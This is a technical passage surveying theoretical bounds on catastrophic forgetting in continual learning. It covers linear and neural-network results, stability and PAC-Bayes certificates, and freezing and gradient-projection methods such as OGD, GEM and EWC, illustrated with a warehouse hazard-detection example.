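For longer sequences of tasks, Evron and colleagues assume that the model has enough weights to fit each task in many ways, that one set of weights fits all the tasks at once, and that training on each task runs until its loss is zero. Forgetting is then the average loss on the tasks seen so far. They scale the data so that no task's loss can exceed 1 at the start. The loss is measured on the training examples, so a separate argument would have to cover new examples.

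If tasks can come in any order, there is no useful guarantee against forgetting. Evron and colleagues proved that some sequences of $k$ tasks, each seen once, bring forgetting to within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the maximum. This can happen when the tasks drift slowly, which can do more damage than a sudden change. In the two-task example, a jump of 90 degrees from task one to task two causes no forgetting. If the input instead turns by 90 degrees in 30 steps of 3 degrees, with a new task at each step, each step raises the loss on the preceding task by only 0.003, so a test on that task alone would always pass. But each step also turns the model's remaining error a little and barely shrinks it. By the end the error points along the first input, and the loss on task one is 0.92.

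If the tasks return in a fixed cycle, such as morning, noon, evening and night, forgetting must shrink towards zero. It also shrinks, on average, if each task is drawn at random. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2026) improved the random-order results by proving that fitting one task to completion is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. In the table, $k$ is the number of fits, $T$ the number of different tasks, $d$ the number of weights, and $r$ the number of independent examples in a task (the maximum over tasks for cycles, the average for random orders).

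| Order of tasks | Limit on worst-case forgetting | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, each task once | None below the maximum of 1 | 2022 |
| Two tasks, alternating | About $1/(2e(k-1))$ | 2022 |
| Cycle of three or more | The smaller of $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and $T^2(d-r)/(2k)$, once $k > T^2$ | 2022 |
| Random, with repeats | $9(d-r)/k$ | 2022 |
| Random, with repeats | Order of the smallest of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, $\sqrt{d-r}/k$ and $\sqrt{Tr}/k$ | 2026 |
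| Random, each task once | Order of the smaller of $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$ and $(d-r)/T$ | 2026 |

Some of these limits are uninformative until the model has been fitted many times. For a cycle of ten tasks, $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ drops below 1 only after 10,000 fits, or 1,000 complete cycles. With a million more weights than independent examples, the 2022 limit for random orders takes 9 million fits to drop below 1. The later limit of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ is much better for models with many weights because it does not depend on model size, but halving it takes 16 times as many fits. The result for tasks seen once matters most to a system that cannot revisit old data, since it shows that a random order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in long sequences. Someone still has to ensure that the order is random, which is not possible when, for example, the tasks follow a manufacturer's product launches.

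Penalizing movement away from the previous weights can also help. In the two-task example at 45 degrees, a penalty equal to the squared distance moved halves the correction. This lowers the loss on task one from 0.25 to 0.0625 and raises the loss on task two from zero to 0.125, so their sum falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. A stronger penalty makes sense later in a sequence, when there are more old tasks to forget. Levinstein and colleagues develop this idea in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025).

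All the rates in the table require a set of weights that fits every task exactly. No such weights exist if two tasks give the same input different labels. If the labels are 0 and 1, learning the second task raises the loss on the first from 0 to 1, even though the angle is 0 degrees. Random noise in the labels can also increase forgetting. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) derives the expected forgetting for linear models with noisy labels when part of the model is frozen. One term is the noise variance in the new task multiplied by $n/(p-n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of new examples and $p$ is the number of trainable weights. With 100 new examples, the multiplier is 10 for 111 trainable weights and 0.1 for 1,101.

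### A neural network with a proved limit

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, proved what they believe to be the first explicit formulas for forgetting in a neural network trained by gradient descent. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Training adjusts those weights, while the output weights stay fixed at plus or minus 1.

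Each task is an XOR problem, a standard test case in which one class forms two clusters of points, to the east and west of a centre, and the other forms two clusters to the north and south. No linear model can separate the classes. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and each of the $K$ tasks has its own pair of axes, at right angles to the axes of every other task. The clusters have little noise, and the number of tasks may grow only very slowly with $d$.

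Under these conditions, forgetting tends to zero as $d$ grows if the number of examples per task is on the order of $d^2K$, the learning rate times the number of steps is on the order of $d^2$, and the number of hidden units is at least on the order of $d^8K^4$. For three tasks in ten dimensions, these formulas give 300 examples per task and 8.1 billion hidden units. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so these figures show only the scale. The proved bound on forgetting falls slowly, as one over a power of $\log d$, and going from a thousand dimensions to a million only doubles $\log d$.

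The proof also leads to the unexpected prediction that more data for later tasks should reduce forgetting of the first, even though the tasks have nothing in common. The weights that training adds for a later task depend on an average over that task's examples. With unlimited data, this average would have almost no effect on the first task's inputs, because the axes are at right angles. A small sample leaves random errors in the average, and some of these affect the first task. Taheri and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits, with 50 examples of the first task and 15 repetitions. More data for the second task generally reduced forgetting of the first.

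For new examples, the theorem needs a further limit on the gap between training loss and true loss at the end of the sequence. Taheri and colleagues proved one that holds for almost any data, on average over the first task's training examples:

$$\text{gap} \lesssim \frac{S}{n}\, e^{\,S(K-k+1)/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $S$ is the learning rate times the number of steps per task, $n$ is the number of examples, and $k$ is the position of the old task among the $K$ tasks. The sign $\lesssim$ means that the bound omits a constant factor. If $S = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and there are five later tasks, the bound without that constant is about 4 for a network with 10,000 hidden units and 0.018 for one with a million. The first value is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

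The theory covers the lazy regime, in which a very wide network trains briefly and its weights stay close to their starting values. Taheri and colleagues show that in this regime a fixed penalty on distance from the previous weights is equivalent to a smaller learning rate, so it doesn't improve the rates they prove. In networks used in practice, the weights usually move much further. In the experiments, forgetting fell as the network widened from 100 to 1,000 units, with almost no further gain at 10,000, which suggests that the trends hold beyond the theorem. But the theorem gives no bound on forgetting for those smaller networks.

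In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) study tasks that depend on one another. They believe their bounds are informative in some cases where earlier bounds are vacuous.

### Algorithmic stability

Zheng and colleagues do not assume a particular network or a particular relation between tasks. They start by splitting population forgetting into parts. Let $\hat R_i$ be the average loss on the training examples of task $i$, as opposed to the true risk $R_i$. For each old task,

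$$R_i(w_T) - R_i(w_i) = \underbrace{R_i(w_T) - \hat R_i(w_T)}_{\text{gap at the end}} + \underbrace{\hat R_i(w_T) - \hat R_i(w_i)}_{\text{empirical forgetting}} + \underbrace{\hat R_i(w_i) - R_i(w_i)}_{\text{gap after learning task } i}$$

Empirical forgetting is the rise in loss on the old training examples. The two gaps compare those examples with new ones.

Algorithmic stability limits the gaps. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the model it produces. Such an algorithm cannot have memorised its examples, so it should do about as well on new ones. To measure the effect, imagine two runs that make the same random choices but differ in one of the $n$ examples of task $i$. At most steps both runs pick the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the learning rate is not too large, such a step cannot push the two sets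 of weights further apart. With probability $1/n$ a step picks the example that differs, and then it separates the runs by at most $2\eta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the steepest possible slope of the loss. Adding up $N$ steps and converting distance into loss gives

$$\text{each gap} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \eta_t$$

Later tasks don't increase this limit, because their steps can't push the runs apart either.

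Empirical forgetting requires a different calculation. One step on new data changes the old loss by about $-\eta$ times the inner product of the old and new gradients, a number that is positive when the gradients point in similar directions. The slope also changes along the way. If $\beta$ limits how fast it can change, the resulting error is at most $\beta\eta^2L^2/2$ per step. At a constant rate $c$, the sum over all later steps is

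$$\text{empirical forgetting} \le -G + \frac{\beta c^2L^2}{2}\,N(T-i)$$

where $G$ adds up the expected inner products, each multiplied by the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues call it cumulative gradient alignment. Gradient projection methods try to keep such inner products from going negative.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, $L$ and $\beta$ are both 1, each task has 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, and five tasks follow the old one. Each gap is at most 0.02, but the second-order term is $0.00005 \times 50{,}000 = 2.5$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this term makes the limit vacuous unless alignment offsets it. The whole limit is $2.54 - G$, so guaranteeing that the loss rises by at most 0.05 requires $G$ to be at least 2.49. The inner products would then have to average about 0.005 over the 50,000 later steps, where the largest possible value is 1. If they average −0.005 instead,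 the limit is about 5.

The learning-rate schedule makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues compare the constant rate with two that decay. One sets the rate at step $t$ to $c/t$ and returns to $c$ whenever a task begins, while the other keeps decaying across tasks. The table uses the same numbers for the second of seven tasks, and its last column gives the greatest distance the weights can move during the five later tasks.

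| Schedule | Each gap, at most | Second-order term | Greatest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Decay that restarts with each task | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.49 |
| Decay that continues across tasks | 0.000001 | 0.000000002 | 0.013 |

The numbers in the bottom row are tiny because the weights barely move. With $L = 1$, the loss on any example can change by no more than the distance the weights move, which limits both forgetting and the improvement on all five new tasks together to at most 0.013. The schedule comes close to the updater that does nothing. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues on 100 classes of images in ten tasks, continuous decay likewise kept forgetting near zero and gave the lowest average accuracy of the schedules.

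The figure of 0.02 requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have, although the bound on empirical forgetting holds without convexity. For non-convex losses, Zheng and colleagues bound the gaps only for the decaying schedules, and the effect of a replaced example can grow during later tasks. With $\beta = 100$ and everything else as before, the growth factor is at most about $10^{22}$ for the restarting schedule and 3.5 for continuous decay. For the restarting schedule, the bound on the final gap reverts to the vacuous value $N/n = 1$.

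The bound is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, $L$ and $\beta$ must hold for all possible weights, and for most networks nobody knows finite values that do. Most image networks have units that output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones through unchanged. These units make the slope jump, so no finite $\beta$ may exist. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be restrictive. Second, $G$ depends on the path that training takes. Estimating it requires examples of the old task, and a developer who has kept such examples can directly measure how much the loss on them rises. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining which choices cause forgetting than for certifying a particular update.

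### Certificates computed from data

PAC-Bayes bounds take another approach. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The learner produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. Before seeing the data it must commit to a distribution $P$, the prior. After training it has a new distribution $Q$, the posterior. The bound limits the average true loss under $Q$ by the average training loss plus a charge for how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. One common form for a single task with $m$ examples and a loss between 0 and 1 holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

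$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, a divergence of 50 puts the error bound 5.4 percentage points above the training error. A divergence of 5,000 puts it 50 points above, so for a two-way choice the bound is worse than the error rate from guessing.

In *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, Friedman and Meir adapt this to a sequence of tasks by using the posterior from each task as the prior for the next. Their bound limits the average loss on each task just after the model has learned it:

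$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(Q_i) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\hat R_i(Q_i) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,Q_{i-1})\right] + C$$

Here the user sets $\lambda$, and $C$ depends on $\lambda$, the number of examples and the number of tasks. Evaluating the right-hand side doesn't require knowing the true distribution. A developer can estimate the training losses by drawing weights from each posterior, and can calculate the divergence exactly if the distributions are Gaussian. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for several image problems. It also gives oracle bounds, which help explain which task sequences are hard but can't be computed from data because they contain unknown quantities, such as the true loss of the best possible model.

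This bound measures how well the system learns. The do-nothing updater scores badly on it because its training losses stay high, even though its divergence is zero. But the bound doesn't limit forgetting, since a model could learn each task well, forget it during the next, and still satisfy the bound. The same two researchers address forgetting in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), which gives data-dependent bounds for any model and any algorithm that stores no old examples. PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind normally cover a model that draws its weights at random for each prediction, so a developer who deploys one fixed set of weights needs a further argument.

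*Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (2025) produces a certificate for the model after each task. Its method, Continual Pick-to-Learn, keeps a small set of representative examples. The theory applies when a small subset of the training data determines the model completely. The remaining examples then serve almost as a test set, since the model does not depend on them. The bound only has to allow for the many ways of choosing the subset. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples determine the model, and it makes no errors on the other 9,900. A standard calculation then gives an upper bound of about 5.7 percent on its true error rate, with 95 percent confidence. A separate test set of the same size would give a bound of 0.03 percent. The first bound is looser because the same data is used for both training and certification.

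### Limits on memory and computation

Other theorems show what no method can achieve in general. *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) gives each task a set of acceptable weights and defines an optimal learner as one that always finds weights acceptable for every task so far, if any exist. Such a learner must retain everything about the old sets that might matter for a future task, which the paper calls perfect memory. It must also find weights that belong to all of these sets. For arbitrary sets this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

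Neither obstacle is serious in linear regression. The acceptable weights for each task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and a common point can be found by solving linear equations. A model with $d$ weights needs to store at most $d$ independent equations. In the two-task example, a learner that stored the first input and its label could fit both tasks exactly at any angle. The hardness result therefore does not rule out efficient methods for problems with a helpful structure, or methods that accept a small loss on old tasks.

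In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) consider a learner that sees $k$ tasks in turn, carries $m$ bits of memory from each to the next, and is allowed a small error. They proved that, in the worst case, $m$ must grow in proportion to $k$. A simple case makes this plausible. If each task consists of 1,000 new questions with arbitrary yes-or-no answers, a learner that can still answer all of them after $k$ tasks must carry about $1{,}000k$ bits.

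The lower bound implies that no method with a fixed amount of memory can guarantee low error on every old task for all task sequences, however long. It does not rule out continual learning over a moderate number of tasks, or over tasks that share most of their structure. The weights count as memory here, so a model with seven billion 16-bit weights starts with 112 billion bits. Chen and colleagues also show that a learner needs much less memory if it can go through the whole sequence several times.

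### Checking whether a bound applies

Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot wants to claim that learning to sort parcels will not raise the rate of missed hazards by more than one percentage point, and a developer offers one of these theorems in support.

The operator should first check which quantity is bounded, which is the left-hand side of the inequality. A bound on cumulative loss is not a bound on forgetting, and a bound on average forgetting does not limit the loss on hazards alone. If the bound holds only in expectation, Markov's inequality can turn it into a statement about a single run, because a non-negative quantity has at most a 10 percent chance of reaching ten times its expected value. For example, if the expected miss rate after all training is provably no more than 1.5 percent, there is at most a 10 percent chance that the operator's own model misses 15 percent or more.

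Some of the assumptions are easy to test. The developer can train a model on all the available data at once to see whether one set of weights can fit all the tasks. A training loss that stays well above zero is strong evidence against that assumption. Inner products between the inputs, or the gradients, of different tasks measure how far the tasks are from being orthogonal. Pictures of hazards and pictures of parcels come from the same camera and share edges, shadows and backgrounds, so the condition of Taheri and colleagues probably fails. The training code shows whether the optimiser is the one in the theorem. A proof for plain stochastic gradient descent does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

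Constants such as $L$ and $\beta$ are harder to determine. The steepest slope a developer observes in training is only a lower bound on $L$, because a steeper one may exist elsewhere. Putting an observed value into the formula therefore produces an estimate, and the developer should label it as an estimate in the safety document.

If the assumptions hold, the developer can calculate the bound and compare it with the claim. A limit of 2.5 on the rise in the error rate is vacuous, because an error rate can't rise by more than 1. A limit of 0.3 is informative but still 30 times too weak for the claim. The developer can't make this comparison with bounds that omit constant factors, like most of the rates for random task orders, until someone extracts the constants from the proof.

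The developer should also compare the bound with a direct test. Testing the updated model on 1,000 independent hazard images gives a margin of 3.9 points, whatever the architecture and optimiser. A theorem that also needs the old images but gives a weaker result has no advantage for that update. A theorem can be more useful when the old images no longer exist, or when the operator needs a limit on updates that have not happened yet.

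## Freezing weights and restricting gradients

Most of the theorems so far bound how much a system forgets during ordinary training. A developer can also restrict training so that an update doesn't change anything an old task depends on. Freezing, the strictest restriction, keeps the old outputs exactly the same and requires no assumption about the data. Looser restrictions leave more room for learning but give weaker guarantees.

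### Freezing everything an old task uses

A network's output depends on its input, its weights and any other stored numbers it uses. If none of these changes, the output cannot change either. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, built a system on this simple argument. They train an ordinary network, called a column, on the first task and then freeze it. For the second task they add a new column with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in both columns:

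$$h_i^{(2)} = f\big(W_i^{(2)}h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i\,h_{i-1}^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(1)}$ and $h_i^{(2)}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the old and new columns, $f$ sets negative values to zero, and training changes only $W^{(2)}$ and $U$. The connections $U$ run only from the old column to the new one, so the old column's output stays the same for every input, including untested ones.

The new column can still learn well. Rusu and colleagues compared average scores during training with those of a network that learned the same game from scratch. On Atari games, two-column networks reached 132 percent of that baseline, and ordinary fine-tuning, which overwrites the old network, reached 133 percent. On variants of Pong, two-column networks reached 209 percent and fine-tuning reached 181 percent. Each figure is an average of the best 3 of 25 runs. The disadvantage is that every task needs its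 own column, though Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used only a fraction of the added capacity.

Mallya and Lazebnik's *PackNet* (2017) keeps the network at a fixed size. After each task it prunes (removes) the least important weights, then retrains and freezes the rest. The next task can use the removed weights, and a stored mask records which weights each task needs. Errors were mostly within 1 to 2 percent of those from a separate network for each task. Pruning lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, by 0.45 percent. That loss comes before the freeze, so the guarantee covers the slightly less accurate pruned network. Free weights also run out as tasks are added. If each task keeps half of those remaining, the sixth task starts with 3 percent of the network's weights free.

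Developers of large language models can get the same guarantee by training a separate adapter for each task, for example with low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the original number. Loading an old adapter onto the unchanged base model restores the old model exactly. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer trains one adapter on all the tasks in turn or merges a new adapter into the base.

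### Shared parts and wrong routes

Isolation fails when an old task uses something the developer did not freeze. Many systems give each task its own final layer and share all the layers below. Freezing only an old task's final layer does not protect that task, because training the shared layers on later tasks changes the final layer's inputs.

Shared statistics are easier to overlook. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, subtracts a running average from each feature and divides by a running standard deviation. These statistics can change during training even when every weight is frozen. Suppose a feature has the value 1, and its average and standard deviation on the old task are 0 and 1, so the next layer receives 1. If training on new data moves the average to 2, the next layer receives −1 for the same image. In a common setting, each batch contributes a tenth of the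 updated average, so the average moves 90 percent of the way to its new value in 22 batches. *PackNet* avoids this by freezing the statistics along with the weights. Using a separate set for each task worked even better, but required storing four more lists of numbers per normalisation layer.

The system must also choose the right column, mask or adapter for each input. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that most isolation methods need a label identifying each new input's task. Without such labels, a router has to infer the task. Suppose the robot's frozen column detects 99 percent of hazards, another column detects 20 percent, and the router sends 5 percent of hazard images to the wrong one. The system then detects 95 percent, although no frozen weight has changed. The router can also forget if the developer retrains it for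 each new task.

Routing is easier when tasks look different. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) trained an agent on ten Atari games and let it infer which one it was playing. Telling it the right game improved its total score only modestly. Hazards and parcels are harder to separate because they can appear in the same image. The operator could avoid the router by running the hazard column on every image, which takes extra computation but means the guarantee doesn't depend on routing.

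Even perfect isolation guarantees only that the frozen detector gives the same answer to the same picture. If the warehouse installs new lighting, the camera will produce different pictures, and the detector may become less accurate. It will also keep making its old mistakes until someone unfreezes the weights.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

Gradient projection keeps all the weights trainable and removes the harmful part of each update. In orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, introduced, the developer takes a sample of old examples at the end of a task. For each one, the method computes the gradient of the score that the network gives to the correct class. It then converts these gradients into perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and stores them. During the next task, it computes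 the gradient $g$ of the new loss as usual, subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along each stored direction, and takes a step with what remains:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i$$

The stored gradients are those of the network's output rather than its loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero when the network fits an old example well and so contains little information about which directions matter. Farajtabar and colleagues proved that a small enough step along $-\tilde g$ still lowers the new loss, unless the subtraction leaves $\tilde g = 0$.

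This works perfectly in a linear model. In the two-task example, the weights after task one are $(a, 0)$, and the weights $(a, 1)$ fit both tasks. The output's gradient for the first input is the input itself, $(1, 0)$, so OGD allows changes only in the second coordinate. Training on task two therefore ends at $(a, 1)$, with no loss on either task, at any angle above zero.

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so the method reduces forgetting in them but does not prevent it. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. By the end of training, accuracy on the first version was 79.5 percent with OGD and 60.6 percent with plain training. A network trained on all the versions together reached 93.2 percent.

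OGD also uses up capacity, because the network can no longer learn in any stored direction. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the constraint also rules out later improvements on old tasks. The network in this experiment has about 90,000 weights, and the digit collection has 60,000 training images. If every image added an independent gradient, the gradients would block two thirds of all directions after the first task and could block the rest during the second. Farajtabar and colleagues stored only 200 gradients per task. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing the full set of gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

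### Gradient episodic memory

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), introduced by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, stores old examples instead of gradients. At every step it computes the gradient $g$ of the new loss and, for each old task $k$, the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples. If $g \cdot g_k$ is zero or positive for every old task, GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces $g$ with the closest vector whose dot product with every $g_k$ is zero or positive.

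Suppose the one old task has gradient $g_1 = (0, 1)$. A new gradient of $(3, -4)$ has a dot product of −4 with $g_1$, so GEM changes it to $(3, 0)$. GEM leaves a new gradient of $(3, 4)$ unchanged, because that step should help both tasks. OGD with the stored direction $(0, 1)$ would reduce both gradients to $(3, 0)$. GEM can therefore improve old abilities, but it must store old data and compute a gradient for each old task at every step.

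Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state two assumptions: the loss is close to linear over a step, and the stored examples represent the old task. Both matter in practice. On 20 tasks made from 100 image classes, average accuracy was 48.7 percent with 200 stored examples and 65.4 percent with 5,120. On the rotated digits, the backward transfer of +5 points came from a single pass through the data. After five passes it was −2 points, so the constraints had not prevented all forgetting.

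### Why the protection is only first-order

Let $\Delta$ be the total change in the weights since OGD stored its gradients, and let $s(w)$ be the network's score for one old example. For small changes,

$$s(w+\Delta) \approx s(w) + \nabla s(w)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the weights move. OGD makes the middle term zero but does not limit the last one. If the curvature in the direction of $\Delta$ is $h$, the last term equals $\tfrac12 h\|\Delta\|^2$. With a curvature of 10 and an update of length 0.1, the score can change by 0.05. Ten updates in the same direction, each satisfying the orthogonality condition exactly, give a total length of 1 and a change of 5, 100 times as large. A lead of 5 in the score corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 between two classes, so a drift of this size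 can reverse a confident answer.

GEM handles this somewhat better because it recomputes the old gradients at the current weights. If the old loss has a curvature of 10, a first step of 0.1 raises its slope in that direction from 0 to 1, and a second step the same way fails the check. But the check does not block the first step, which is consistent with the stability gap that De Lange and colleagues measured with GEM. OGD's stored gradients were computed at earlier weights, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD performed worse with large learning rates.

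*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) obtains a full guarantee by assuming that the network's output has no curvature as a function of the weights. This holds in the kernel regime, the limit of extremely wide networks, where the output is linear in the weights and its gradients never change. Training on any number of later tasks then leaves the output exactly the same on every old training example whose gradient is in memory.

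They proved that, with a chosen probability, the expected loss on new examples from every task, old or new, is at most the sum of a training-error term, a sampling term and a complexity term. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples in the latest task, the sampling term alone is 0.041 at 95 percent confidence. The complexity term grows with every task that differs from the one before, so a long and varied sequence can make the bound vacuous. The matching bound for plain training has an extra term for forgetting on old tasks.

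Bennani and colleagues also measured forgetting in ordinary networks. The table shows the average, in percentage points of accuracy, for OGD and for a variant that recomputes the gradients of stored examples after each task.

| Tasks | Weights per training example | OGD | With recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| 100 classes of images | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
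| 200 species of birds | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped on the digits, where they had changed during training. It made no difference on the other two datasets, so changing gradients were probably not the main cause of forgetting there. The theorem about unchanged outputs covers only stored training examples, so an incomplete memory may explain part of the forgetting. A method without a theorem can also outperform OGD outside the kernel regime. On the 100-class image dataset, OGD reached an average accuracy of 61.8 percent, while plain gradient descent with settings chosen to limit forgetting reached 72.9 percent.

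### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, forbids no update. It adds a penalty to the new loss $\mathcal{L}_B$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

Here $w_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates the weight's importance to that task. $F_i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the network gives to an answer. The user sets $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

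A quadratic penalty pulls a weight back toward its old value but does not limit how far it can move. For a single weight with an old value of 0, $F = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$, a new loss with a constant slope of 10 moves the weight to 0.1, where the two forces balance. A slope of 1,000 moves it to 10. If the old loss rises by $\tfrac12 w^2$, the damage is 0.005 in the first case and 50 in the second, with the same penalty setting. A larger $\lambda$ would help, but nobody can choose a sufficient value without a limit on the slope of future losses. When no set of weights suits both tasks, *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* describes the outcome as a compromise.

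If the training log shows that the total loss ended lower than it started, the developer knows that the final penalty is no larger than the fall in the new loss. But the penalty is only an estimate of the damage and can be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it by adding random noise to the weights of a game-playing network. Noise in directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, hurt the score as much as noise that merely avoided the important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

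The importance values also depend on how the code computes them. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods and found that the best setting of $\lambda$ differed between them by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper may offer far less protection than it did there. Popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for a weight, squaring first gives an average importance of 9, while adding first gives 0 and leaves the weight unprotected. On five tasks made from ten classes of images, EWC raised accuracy from 69.5 percent to 84.9 percent with the exact calculation and to 83.4 percent with the batch version.

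Newer versions keep the penalty but estimate the weights' importance differently. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the separate importance values with an approximation that includes interactions between weights. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still presents the original form as an approach to continual training. Neither version limits how far a new loss can move the weights.

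### The shared geometry

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, showed that these methods all control much the same quantity. If training on an old task ended at a minimum of its loss, the slope there is zero, and a small later change $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_o\Delta$, where $H_o$ is the curvature of the loss on old task $o$. Starting from zero forgetting, the next update keeps it at zero if and only if

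$$\Delta^{\top}\Big(\sum_{o} H_o\Big)\Delta = 0$$

The update may therefore move only in directions where every old loss is flat. EWC penalizes an estimate of the increase in the old losses, while projection methods try to keep that increase at zero. Freezing keeps it at zero by leaving the old weights unchanged. The theorem assumes that training reaches a minimum on every task and that the solutions for all the tasks lie close together.

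Lanzillotta and colleagues proved that OGD meets the condition if it stores a gradient for every output on every old example. This does not contradict the first-order argument, because the loss is very flat around a perfect fit. With squared loss, an output that drifts 0.05 from a perfect fit adds only 0.0025 to the loss, while one that drifts 5 adds 25, so 100 times the drift adds 10,000 times the loss.

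They also studied gradient projection memory (GPM), which stores the inputs each layer received on old tasks and allows only weight changes that leave the layer's response to those inputs unchanged. They proved zero forgetting for GPM without requiring the solutions to be close. The proof covers networks whose units set negative values to zero and assumes no interaction between layers in the curvature. A simpler argument is enough for the stored inputs themselves. If the first layer responds as before, the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to the output. This holds however far the weights move, provided the memory is complete and the biases and statistics stay fixed.

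Their experiments with five tasks of rotated digits fit this analysis. With a learning rate of 0.00001, OGD and GPM both forgot little. With a rate of 0.01, GPM still forgot little, but OGD forgot about as much as plain training. They also checked how well the slope and curvature at the old minimum predict forgetting under plain training. At the low rate, the more favourable case, the loss rose by 0.30 on average and the prediction was off by 0.15, half the rise. At the high rate, the loss rose by 2.26 and the prediction was off by 1.55.

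### Checks for each method

For a system that relies on freezing, the developer should store a set of old inputs with their outputs and run them again after each update, on the same hardware and software. The outputs should match to the last digit, and any difference shows that some shared part has changed. This test covers only the stored inputs, so the developer should also directly compare the stored weights, masks, normalisation statistics and image preparation settings. If all of these match, the frozen part behaves identically on every input.

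The router needs its own test after every update that affects it. The system's miss rate on hazards is at most the frozen column's miss rate plus the share of hazard images that go to the wrong column. The robot's earlier test result, 10 misses in 1,000 images, limits the column's miss rate to 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the router made no mistakes on 1,000 images, its error rate is at most 0.3 percent with the same confidence. Together, these results limit the system's miss rate to 2.0 percent with 90 percent confidence. As long as the column stays frozen and the hazards come from the same distribution, only the router needs retesting.

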